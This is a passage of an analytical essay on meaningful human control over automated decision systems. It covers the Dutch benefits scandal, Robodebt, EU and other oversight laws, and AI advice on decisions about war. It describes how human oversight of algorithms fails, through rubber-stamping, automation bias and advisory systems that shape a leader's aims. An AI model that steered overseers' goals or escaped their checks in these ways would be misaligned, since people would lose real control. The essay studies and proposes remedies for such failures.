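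A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. It also found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal later put to Cabinet did not mention the problem. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court.

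By then the Australian government had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It agreed to repay the roughly A$751 million it had collected from 381,000 of them and cancelled the remaining debts. It paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action in 2021 and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

### Did the software fail, or did it obey?

One could say that neither system failed to track the state's reasons. Dutch ministers wanted to be tough on fraud, and parliament passed a law without a hardship clause, although the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had warned that leaving one out could cause grave injustice. Australian ministers wanted to save money. On this view, both systems implemented bad policy faithfully, and looking for a failure of control is a mistake.

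The answer depends on which of the state's reasons one has in mind.

| Reasons to be tracked | Dutch benefits agency | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' wish to recover money | Mostly tracked | Tracked, until the state had to repay it |
| The official purpose | Not tracked: checks meant to prevent large repayments often caused them | Not tracked: the scheme could not tell who owed money |
| The law | Partly tracked: officials applied the strict rules on repayment but not the rules on reminders or discrimination | Not tracked: the law looked at each fortnight |
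| Claimants' interest in fair treatment | Not tracked | Not tracked |

Robodebt fails the tracking condition unless the only reason counted is a wish for revenue, because its method didn't establish whether people owed the debts, and everything else depended on that. Parliament passed the statute, and the departments ran a scheme that didn't follow it. If meaningful human control means control by a particular agent, parliament had lost control to the departments, much as a council loses control to an official who rigs its housing software.

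The Dutch case is less clear. Parliament had written a severe law, and the agency mostly applied it severely. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, according to the University of Antwerp. But in October 2019 the court ruled that the same law left room for proportionality, so a milder reading had perhaps been available before then. Anyone who takes the law as the relevant reason has to say which reading of it counts.

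The policy even shaped what the model learned. It learned from claims that officials had marked "incorrect", and under the strict rules they could mark a claim that way for a trivial omission. The model may therefore have become good at predicting which families would break the rules, rather than which had committed fraud or even received too much money.

If the Dutch agency had kept its rules but chosen files by hand rather than with its model, most of the harm would probably have remained, since families whose files were selected in other ways fared no better. If it had kept the model but asked families to repay only the excess they had received, they would still have faced unequal scrutiny and late payments, which are serious harms but would not have bankrupted many people. Law and management therefore account for most of the damage, and the model for much of the discrimination in who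 was exposed to it.

In Australia, a clerk with a calculator could have averaged incomes and produced the same false debts. The fault was in the method, which people chose. But the software applied it to 433,000 people faster than clerks could have, and it removed the checks by clerks, some of whom would have noticed the payslips and might have stopped it. There would have been far less harm without the method or without the software, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the harm to each.

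### Who understood, and who was answerable?

The tracing condition gives a different result. In the Dutch case, the data specialists knew which indicators the model used and could have worked out that people would object to the one about citizenship. Under the 2018 wording, one such specialist may be enough to satisfy the condition for how the model *selected* files. The condition probably fails under the stricter version, which also requires that people be able to live up to their role.

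The tracing condition fails more clearly for the repayments. The officials knew what happened to families but could not change the rules. Their managers had more authority, but the department's legal advice was that they were merely carrying out the law. Ministers could have proposed a new law, but they were poorly informed. In April 2022, the Ministerie van Financiën had to correct what it had told parliament four months earlier, because the agency had also passed the risk scores to teams investigating fraud. The ministry could hardly have understood the system's effects if it didn't know where the scores went. Knowledge and authority were divided here much as they are between programmers and commanders, except that many of the people with the knowledge did feel responsible and said so.

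The cabinet's resignation did not fix this. By resigning, the cabinet answered to the public for the affair as a whole, but it could do so without any minister having understood the model or its consequences.

Robodebt comes closer to meeting the tracing condition. Some officials knew that averaging was inaccurate and had been told that it was unlawful, and they could expect to be blamed if the scheme went wrong. The Royal Commission referred individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings. An organisation can thus have people whom it is fair to blame and still run a system that gets basic facts wrong, which is why tracing alone did not help Mia.

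If ministers' wish for revenue were the only reason that mattered, Robodebt might pass both tests, as the unlawful commander's attack did. That seems wrong for a public body, because officials have no authority to pursue savings outside the law. A public system should therefore have to track at least the law. By that standard, neither Robodebt nor the Dutch system was under meaningful human control, although the Dutch system would have been harder to judge if the agency had sent its reminders and left out citizenship.

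### Courts

Judges also apply general rules to individual cases, and software can help or, in principle, replace them. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) draw on debates about weapons and surgical robots to ask how much control judges should keep. They assign three roles to the person in control: to catch the machine's errors, to be accountable for the result, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's freedom and welfare. They don't use the tracking and tracing conditions, but the first role overlaps with tracking and the second is close to tracing. The third goes further than either condition, since it would matter even if the software never made a mistake.

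They distinguish four arrangements. In the first, a judge decides with the software's support. In the second, the software recommends a decision that the judge approves or rejects, giving reasons for any departure from it. In the third, the software issues a binding decision that a person checks only if a party asks. In the fourth, the software's decision is final. They would allow the third arrangement for routine matters but not for decisions that affect fundamental rights. They reject the fourth in principle, with a possible exception for rights that people are free to give up, if everyone concerned consents.

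Robodebt resembled the third arrangement. The debt stood unless the person challenged it, and many people did not know how. Van den Hoven's argument reveals a problem with the second arrangement. If judges must give reasons for departing from the software but not for following it, the software's recommendation will nearly always be the easiest decision to defend. A court could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons in both cases, or by having judges write down a provisional view before they see the recommendation.

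Amoroso and Tamburrini also worry that case law would stagnate. Software that learns from past judgments applies them uniformly, but it can't revise them when society's moral views change. This would be an unusual tracking failure, since the system would respond correctly to reasons that people no longer hold. Human judges can be slow too, as the Dutch court was when it upheld the harsh reading while thousands of families suffered. But the court eventually changed its interpretation, even though the text of the law had stayed the same. A program trained on its earlier judgments would have had no basis for making that change.

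### Rules, appeals and the division of labour

Written rules ought to make tracking easier in an office than almost anywhere else, because testers can compare the system's behaviour with the reasons it should respond to. Testing Robodebt on two invented claimants like Mia and Noah would have exposed its fault before the first letter went out. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a related conclusion that Italy's highest administrative court reached in 2019: a public body that uses an algorithm must be able to state its technical formula as a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand. Robodebt's assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight would not have lasted long if officials had been required to state it as such a rule.

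Rules hinder tracking when they leave no room for reasons that lawmakers did not foresee. The Dutch rules were clear, and the agency could follow them closely while ignoring the difference between a fraudster and a parent who forgot to sign a form. Strict rules can also weaken tracing, because an official who applies them can say that the decision was the legislature's, and the legislature can say that it never intended the result.

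Appeals bring in facts and reasons that the system has missed. In the Dutch sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, applicants filed 67 objections or requests for revision, and the agency accepted 46 of them, which suggests that many complaints were justified. But across all 93,000 claims, people lodged only about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. People who are ill, in debt or unsure of the language are less likely to object, and they are also the people a strict system is most likely to hurt. A small number of appeals may therefore be a sign of failure, even if an office treats it as a sign of success.

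Winning an appeal helps other people only if the office changes its practice. In 2017 a member of an Australian tribunal ruled several times that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at the member's level. The agency corrected the individual cases, but the scheme continued to produce the same error for everyone else. Offices could prevent this by requiring somebody with authority over the software to respond publicly whenever the same objection succeeds more than a few times.

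The division of labour also has mixed effects. The data protection authority and a parliamentary committee in the Netherlands, and the courts in Australia, did much to end the two scandals. They could do so because they did not answer to the people running the systems. Inside an agency, however, dividing the work separates those who understand the software from those who know the law and those who meet the claimants. In Australia, one department ran Robodebt while another was responsible for the policy and legislation behind it, which made it easier for each to assume that the other had dealt with the legal problem. A named official responsible for the whole system could bring this knowledge together, but only if she also had the power to suspend the system.

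## Do legal duties of human oversight secure the two conditions?

Laws on automated decisions mostly place duties on someone near the end of the process, such as the caseworker who sees the software's recommendation before a letter goes out. Tracking and tracing apply to the whole chain, from the legislator who writes a rule to the clerk who carries it out. A public body can therefore obey the oversight rules and still fail either condition, because a caseworker may do her part well when nobody above her has checked the method or could answer for it.

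### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties, including human oversight under Article 14, on "high-risk" systems, such as those that authorities use to decide who gets benefits. These duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Benefits offices therefore do not have to comply with Article 14 yet.

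Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page and the law firm activeMind.legal both reproduce the text.

| The overseer must be able to | Does it serve tracking? | Does it serve tracing? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Yes, if someone then corrects the anomalies | Yes, but only the part about knowledge |
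| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | A little | No |
| Interpret its output correctly | Yes, in single cases | Yes, because it helps someone explain a decision |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, in single cases | Not by itself |
| Stop it safely | Yes, once someone has noticed a fault | Not by itself |

The duty on understanding is close to the first half of the tracing condition. Nothing on the list matches the second half, which requires the same person to know that they are answerable. Another article requires the public body to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but not to tell them what they will have to answer for. An office could meet these duties with an overseer who knows the software well but assumes that her manager is responsible for the results. The programmers in the weapons example likewise assumed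 that the commanders were responsible.

Much of Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people *can* oversee it. This is a legal form of meta-task responsibility, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will oversee the system.

Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest duty on the list, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

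An override helps the system respond to a reason the software missed, but it corrects only one case at a time. It would have done little for the Dutch benefits officials, who could dispute the selection of a file but not the repayment rules. Stopping the software could prevent the same error in every later case. But this is hardly safe in a benefits office if it also halts payments, so the office has to decide in advance who gets paid while the software is off.

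Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps with tracking, though each person may rely on the other to be careful.

Other parts of the Act cover decisions made earlier in the chain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists neighbouring articles on risk management, data governance, record keeping and accuracy. Records help people trace an outcome back to earlier decisions, and the other three duties bear on tracking. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, as Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*. They point out that these duties do not apply to a system outside the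 high-risk category, even if it turns out to affect people's rights severely. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers simple software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law allows with suitable safeguards. Public bodies can usually rely only on the last exception.

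This right alone serves neither condition, because it doesn't require that decisions respond to the right reasons or that anyone understand the software. It also stops applying once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such wording may encourage agencies to add a person who rubber-stamps the result. The EU's Court of Justice made this evasion harder in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even if a person formally approves or refuses the loan.

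Laws that allow fully automated decisions often give people, as a safeguard, the right to have someone reconsider the result. This serves tracking because it brings in facts that the software missed, but only for people who ask. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the harm may already be done by the time they get an answer.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), has a more demanding reading. It advised the government that a fully automated decision must itself take citizens' interests into account and remain explainable to them. This requirement comes close to the tracking condition, since it concerns how the software behaves rather than whether a clerk is present. The authority also found that Dutch law wrongly leaves each agency to create the safeguards, a task Article 22 gives to the legislature.

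### When is human intervention meaningful?

According to the Dutch authority, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, and not the computer's, determines the consequences. It explained how to achieve this in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft that it published in March 2025 and revised that July after a public consultation.

The person who assesses a case should be able to consider all the relevant facts, including ones the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm may mistake an unusually high amount for fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma. It may also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the claimant's address is protected. Both examples concern tracking and show what a person can add even to software that usually works well.

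Assessors should also understand broadly how the algorithm reaches its results, which helps meet the knowledge requirement of the tracing condition. If nobody can master both the software and the subject, the guidance suggests using a team. A team would help the office make better decisions, but knowledge and responsibility could end up with different people unless at least one member has both.

Other advice concerns working conditions. An office can ask assessors to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer and mix randomly chosen files with those the algorithm selected. It should give assessors enough time and avoid displays that prejudge the case, such as a risk score in red. Assessors also need real authority to overrule the algorithm, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that they may not use that authority if their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

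That warning points to a tension with tracing, because the prospect of blame also makes van den Hoven's official follow the software. An employer can reduce the pressure to follow it by judging assessors on how carefully they considered the case, whether or not they agreed with the software, and by making someone more senior answer for errors in the method.

The guidance doesn't cover whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. But it warns designers not to focus only on human intervention, because a decision may be unethical however good that intervention is.

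### How Dutch agencies intervene

In August 2025 the authority's letter *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) reported on the Dutch tax administration's own answers about more than 100 tools that select files for attention. According to those answers, a person intervened after selection for more than three quarters of the tools and nobody did for almost 15%. For a few, the administration didn't know. Some tools don't need a person because their selections have no significant consequences, but the administration still had to find out which selections had such consequences.

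The answers about the tools' origins are more worrying. Staff had based the selection criteria on "general experience" for 40% of the tools, and on statistical analysis for fewer than 10%. For almost 15%, there was no record of how staff had chosen the criteria. Fewer than 10% of the tools had a completed data protection assessment, which the GDPR usually requires for such tools. Without records, nobody can trace a selection back to the person who chose the criteria, even if an official reviews every file. The oldest tool dated from the mid-1990s, so the people who designed it may well have left.

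Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) report a wider survey of such tools in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. They asked 86 Dutch public service bodies to complete a questionnaire, but only 36 did. They also held group interviews with 11 bodies, nearly all of which said they had meaningful human intervention. The researchers didn't check this in practice, and one body admitted that it did not quite meet the authority's standard and that its staff received no explanation of what the system had done.

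Some bodies hide from staff why a file was selected, so that they will judge it without prejudice. This can help tracking, although it makes the assessor less able to explain the system. The two conditions can therefore require different officials, one to judge the case independently and another to understand and answer for the selection method. A law that requires every assessor to understand the software could make the first official's judgement worse.

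Drouen and colleagues also heard that human intervention has little value if staff have no discretion. If a clerk must follow the same decision tree as the computer, the computer may be fairer and make fewer mistakes. For this reason, one body had recently replaced its fixed steps with a process that lets staff use their judgement.

### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. For decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, the 2021 version, which Green quotes, requires "specific human intervention points" and a human to make the final decision. Intervention points can serve tracking if the person at that point can bring in new facts. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not on its own serve tracking or tracing, as Herbert's rejection of April showed.

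Other parts of the directive contribute more to tracing. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it and publish the result. Under the 2021 version, the department's most senior civil servant also had to approve systems in the second-highest of four impact levels, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve those in the highest. Requiring approval places responsibility with people who can refuse the system. Tracing also requires that they understand what they are approving, and their signature is weak evidence that they do.

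### Green's objection

Green thinks most oversight rules falsely assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Of the 41 policies he surveyed from around the world, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

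He cites several kinds of research against that assumption. Psychologists have found that people, including experts, follow wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems that a system doesn't flag. In experiments, people are bad at telling an algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones. Algorithmic advice can make their own predictions more accurate, but they are usually wrong when they depart from it. Some of these experiments also found racial bias in how people used the advice. Work on automation suggests that people lose skills they no longer practise and feel less responsible. In practice, police officers have followed incorrect algorithmic advice that they were free to ignore.

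Overrides can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Caseworkers reverse 100 decisions, of which 40 were wrong and 60 were right. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 120. An auditor would see a 10% override rate and might conclude that oversight works. The final Dutch guidance includes override rates among the things to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Such a rate means little unless somebody also checks a sample of the decisions.

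Green's second claim is that oversight rules make flawed systems look legitimate. The company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, accepted that the tool makes mistakes and encouraged staff to override it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also acknowledged the tool's flaws, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing because they kept their discretion. When a prediction is wrong, the supplier and the agency can then say that the judge or clerk made the decision, so the law itself now creates the scapegoat problem.

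The evidence refutes the idea that adding a person makes an unreliable tool safe, but it doesn't show that oversight never works. Green himself mentions a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Much of the research also measures how accurately people predict an outcome, and a person who does that badly may still be good at noticing that a claimant's address is missing because it is protected.

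Green would still allow algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to publish a written justification of why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would serve tracking by requiring evidence early, and tracing by making senior people commit to reasons. But approval does not guarantee good reasons. The Dutch parliament, for example, approved its harsh benefits law despite a warning.

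### The regulators' case for oversight

The EDPS accepts much of Green's evidence and still defends oversight. In its view, oversight while a system is running matters most, because a person can then stop a harmful result before it takes effect. Designers also can't foresee every situation, so a system that checks benefit claims should pass a case to a person when it detects conflicting income records or undocumented hardship.

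The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also describes how oversight fails. In 2020 an algorithm gave about 40% of British pupils lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change it. From 2017, police in Durham used a tool that estimated the risk of reoffending, and officers often followed its recommendation although the decision was theirs. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS thinks an organisation should treat the system as if it decided by itself. That presumption would prevent an agency from avoiding safeguards just because a clerk had signed the decision.

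The EDPS has since turned these ideas into a voluntary *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for the EU's own institutions. Under the checklist, operators should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. After a failure, the institution should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. Senior managers should be trained in oversight, and institutions should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

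The disagreement with Green is therefore mostly about where to put the effort. Unusual cases are best caught when somebody reads the file, but an error that affects everyone, such as averaging incomes, is best caught before any letters go out. A caseworker who keeps finding the same fault needs a way to get the method changed, and most oversight duties don't provide one.

### Which changes would help?

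To bring the duties closer to tracking, the law should require agencies to test the whole process, including the clerks' instructions, on cases that differ in one relevant respect. Agencies should repeat the tests whenever the software or the law changes. The testing duty should cover simple rule-based programs too, since Robodebt was one. Agencies should also compare the files that a tool selects with a random sample, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends, to find groups that the tool selects too often. A person who reviews a case needs the power to depart from the rule in cases of hardship, not just from the software's output. The law should also require agencies to respond publicly to objections that keep succeeding and to problems that reviewers report.

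For tracing, the law should require every system to have the kind of named official that Robodebt lacked, and require that person to confirm in writing what they are answerable for. This would supply the half of the tracing condition that Article 14 leaves out. The agency should also record who chose the criteria and weights, and keep those records for as long as it uses the system. The official would not have to review individual claims, but someone must still be able to explain each decision to the person it affects.

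The duties should reach the legislature as well. A parliament that passes a benefits law could ask how software will apply it, which facts the software can't take into account, and whether officials may make exceptions. *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025), a letter from the interior ministry, records that the Dutch Senate has asked the government to look into a new way of making laws that algorithms will help to carry out. Scrutiny during lawmaking would have helped the Dutch families more than a better-trained official at the end of the process, because only parliament could have written a hardship clause into the law.

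## Do the conditions hold when AI advises on war and strategy?

The Dutch and Australian systems worked towards aims that ministers had already chosen. A head of government who asks software about a looming war may still be working out what her country should try to achieve. The advice can change what she wants, and the tracking condition doesn't obviously allow for that, even though this use of AI looks safer than a weapon that picks its own targets because she makes the final decision.

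### How a state decides to fight

Civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war, with help from military staff, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and bodies such as parliaments. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes three levels at which AI can enter this process. It can spot enemy vehicles in an image, as junior staff do. It can find patterns in an enemy's movements or communications, as trained analysts do. It can also set out likely scenarios and recommend courses of action, as a senior analyst does. A leader who never uses the software may still receive advice that depends on it.

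A weapon that selects targets operates in a war that somebody has already decided to fight, and its users can normally say what they want it to hit. Müller and colleagues point out that leaders often don't know beforehand what they want from an advisory system, beyond good advice. They add that nobody can show afterwards that the advice was bad, because nobody knows what would otherwise have happened. This is true of a pre-emptive strike, which removes the chance to see whether the enemy was about to attack, but some forecasts can be shown to be wrong. Renic (2026) recalls in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that many Western and Russian experts wrongly expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022.

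### The case for looking beyond weapons

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, introduce 13 companion articles on AI and the decision to go to war, including those by Renic and by Müller and colleagues. They want the debate to move from the battlefield to the "war-room". They think AI could influence the decision either through automated defences that start a war themselves, for instance by retaliating against a cyberattack, or through decision-support systems that inform the people who decide.

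More direct use of AI in decisions about war and strategy has been called "imminent and inevitable", though the people who made this forecast accept that it is speculative. Intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse information, and companies have reportedly tested systems that predict attacks. Several American AI companies have loosened or worked around their own limits on military use since 2024. This evidence makes wider use likely, which is enough to justify concern about it.

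International rules mostly do not cover AI advice on war and strategy. The declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 covers weapons and the law on how to fight, but not the law on whether to fight. A non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which 61 states supported in 2024, goes a little further and mentions escalation and the United Nations Charter. The talks that states agreed to in Geneva in November 2026 are about autonomous weapons.

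Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in 2024. Erskine and Miller doubt that a human in the loop is enough. A president with a few minutes to decide might only endorse an AI's conclusion that she cannot understand or check, like the person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on.

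Balis and O'Neill argue in *Trust in AI* that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer an adequate response to the spread of AI through military command, because AI is becoming too common and advancing too fast. This criticism is fair if the phrase means that a person must approve every output, but tracking and tracing don't require that.

### Four risks and the evidence for them

Erskine and Miller sort the risks into four groups. A policy report from the same project, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), collects many of the proposed remedies.

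| Risk | Main support for it | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Machines displace human judgement, and states misread each other or escalate by accident | Invented scenarios and reasoning about deterrence | Test allies' systems against each other; limit what AI warnings are used for; hold talks between rivals |
| Leaders defer to the system and lose their own skill and judgement | Research in other fields, and reports from Gaza | Train decision-makers; protect time to deliberate |
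| A state cannot explain why it went to war | The opacity of machine learning, and the role of official records in past inquiries | Set minimum standards for governing AI; apportion responsibility even where records are incomplete |
| The state's own structure and culture change for the worse | Theories of organisations, and past failures to introduce technology well | Create an oversight body; employ specialists who fit the system to its users |

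The evidence for the first risk is mostly hypothetical scenarios. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines wars that begin because a system is badly designed, because an enemy has corrupted its data, or because two states' systems react to each other. In one scenario, an underwater vehicle fails to recognize a warning shot. No war is known to have started this way, but the mechanism is plausible because deterrence relies on signals between people.

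Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, is better supported, though little of the evidence comes from decisions about war. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at two American war colleges in October 2023. The officers read nine scenarios and rated how much they would trust the AI in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. Average trust fell to 0.47 when the use of AI led to the most civilian deaths.

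These officers evidently didn't trust all machines equally. But the scenarios described technology that the army was using in a war it was already fighting, so we can learn little from the survey about advice on whether to start one. Officers might also defer more in a real crisis than on a questionnaire.

Erskine and Miller suggest that people will defer more to a language model if they mistake its fluent text for considered judgement. Their claim that such models do not seek the truth and "always make things up" is too sweeping, because a model's argument may be sound and others can often check it. But they are right that a leader shouldn't accept a recommendation just because it reads as if a thoughtful person had written it.

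The case for the other two risks rests largely on analogy. Müller and colleagues discuss American officials who planned strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but nobody had made sure that the app suited the way officials would use it. Müller and colleagues recommend "integrators", specialists who understand both the software and its users, to prevent such failures. The example supports that recommendation, but it can't show that AI would change how a state thinks about war.

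### Control over decision support

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends the idea of meaningful human control from weapons to military decision support. It focuses on time pressure, which can come from the situation or from commanders choosing to hurry.

Nuclear early warning is an example of the first. A missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would need time to check the warning. A high accuracy rate doesn't establish that a particular alarm is real, and AI can make mistakes that a person never would. The system's opacity makes checking even slower.

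Suppose there are 25 minutes in all. If staff now take five minutes to detect and confirm a launch, the leader has 20 minutes left. If AI detects it in one minute but people need six to check the result, she has 18. They could not safely skip the check, because a system that scanned for missiles once a minute and was wrong once in a million times would still raise a false alarm about every two years.

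They illustrate the second kind of time pressure with reports from Gaza by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on anonymous sources. One source said automation had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. Another described a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm he was male, although the system was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases. If these reports are accurate, the check could not have caught the error when Lavender wrongly marked a man.

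Amoroso and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to judge whether a system's perceptions are true, weigh its recommendations, foresee the effects of following them and filter out bad advice. They propose software that slows down high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training that encourages scepticism. They would like a treaty or, failing that, national military manuals to require these measures.

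These proposals would help the system respond to the facts and help somebody understand its limits, but they largely take the human aims as given. This is reasonable for the operational decisions that Amoroso and colleagues mainly discuss, since an officer who reviews targets already has orders and laws to follow. But a head of government deciding whether to fight has to choose the aim.

### When the leader follows the system

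The tracking condition assumes that people have reasons of their own for the system to follow. But a leader in a sudden crisis may have no settled aim. She reads the system's list of options, finds one convincing and adopts the aim it serves. An auditor who later compared her aim with the system's recommendation would find that they matched, but only because she had taken her aim from the recommendation.

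This difficulty follows from the definition of tracking, and some writers on military AI have raised similar worries. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, discusses commanders who become the agents of an AI system's brilliant but incomprehensible strategies. Renic fears systems that "steer rather than sharpen the gaze" and lead people away from the right questions as well as towards wrong answers.

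Renic's historical examples show how a measure of success can replace an aim. American leaders in Vietnam relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and paid too little attention to the country's history and politics. A leader who asks only about the chance of victory may also never decide what victory should achieve. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good forecasting system would surely have predicted the quick military victory that followed, but the country later fell apart.

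A test for tracking is therefore whether the system would have offered different options if the leader had held a different aim. The test has to be worded carefully. If Ines, an invented head of government, takes all her aims from the system, she would have held a different aim only if it had advised her differently. Its options would then have been different too, so the system would seem to pass.

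To avoid this mistake, testers should change the leader's aim directly, keep the facts and the system the same, and see whether the options change. The same kind of test works on a thermometer, whose reading normally changes together with the temperature of the room. If someone warms the bulb with their fingers, the reading rises but the room stays as it was, which shows that the reading depends on the room's temperature and not the reverse.

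### Three options for a head of government

Suppose soldiers from a neighbouring state occupy a small island and detain 30 fishermen. Ines asks her system what she can do, and it offers three options. She could bomb the airfield that supplies the soldiers, with a 70% chance of success. She could blockade the island, with a 60% chance, or land troops, with an 80% chance. She chooses the blockade because it is likely to kill the fewest people.

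Ines has made a real choice and even rejected the option with the best odds. But every percentage is the chance of removing the soldiers within 90 days. When she first heard the news, she mainly wanted the fishermen back. After the briefing, she tells her cabinet that the country must recover the island.

Her staff now run the system again with the same facts and different aims.

| Aim given to the system | Options if it tracks her aim | Options if it does not |
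|---|---|---|
| Recover the island within 90 days | Bombing, blockade, landing | Bombing, blockade, landing |
| Bring the fishermen home alive | Prisoner exchange, mediation, a quiet payment | Bombing, blockade, landing |
| Avoid a wider war | Arbitration, sanctions, a formal protest | Bombing, blockade, landing |

In the last column, Ines can choose how to recover the island, but she cannot influence whether the advice is about recovering it. The system therefore fails the tracking condition with respect to her aims, even though she makes the final decision and could reject all three options.

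One repeated list wouldn't prove this, because the same option may serve several aims and sometimes a country has few choices. The staff should therefore include an aim for which experts already know a different option exists. They should also check the numbers, because a system might add mediation to the list and still rate it by the chance of removing the soldiers. If an official had typed in the 90-day target, the system might be tracking his reasons rather than Ines's.

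A system could pass this test and still have shaped her aim. It might respond perfectly to whatever she enters today after persuading her yesterday that the island mattered most. Checking for this requires a second test that changes the advice but keeps the facts the same. In an exercise, ministers could write down their aims and then receive one of two different lists of options. If those who saw the military list ended up putting the island first and those who saw the diplomatic list put the fishermen first, the lists would be shaping their aims.

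### Good advice also changes minds

AI advice can change a leader's aims without taking away her control. In the policy report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis to see that a rival is acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. A leader who learned this might give up her aim of punishing the rival, and she would be better off for it.

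The leader's distal reason, to protect her people without a needless war, hasn't changed. The system gave her a fact that made a different proximal aim fit that reason better. She could explain her change of aim to her cabinet without mentioning the recommendation, and other advisers could check whether the rival really was afraid.

Ines would have more trouble explaining why the island now matters more than the fishermen if no new fact supports the change. The problem would be worse if she had also learned from years of briefings what counts as the national interest. The system could then match even her most distal reasons because it had supplied them. Its advice might still be wise, but like the software that distributes medical supplies fairly, the system could serve good ends without being under anyone's control.

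### What a head of government would have to know

A head of government easily meets the answerability half of the tracing condition, because she knows that people will hold her responsible for a war. The other half, understanding what the system can do, is harder to meet. Dan Saxon's list of what a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon can be adapted to advice from AI.

| What Saxon's general must consider | What a head of government would have to know |
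|---|---|
| The weapon's accuracy and explosive power compared with alternatives | How often the system has been right about similar crises, compared with human analysts |
| Whether it can comply with the law in that place | Whether lawyers have checked its options against the UN Charter's limits on force |
| Whether staff could switch it off at once | Whether the government could still reach a decision without it |
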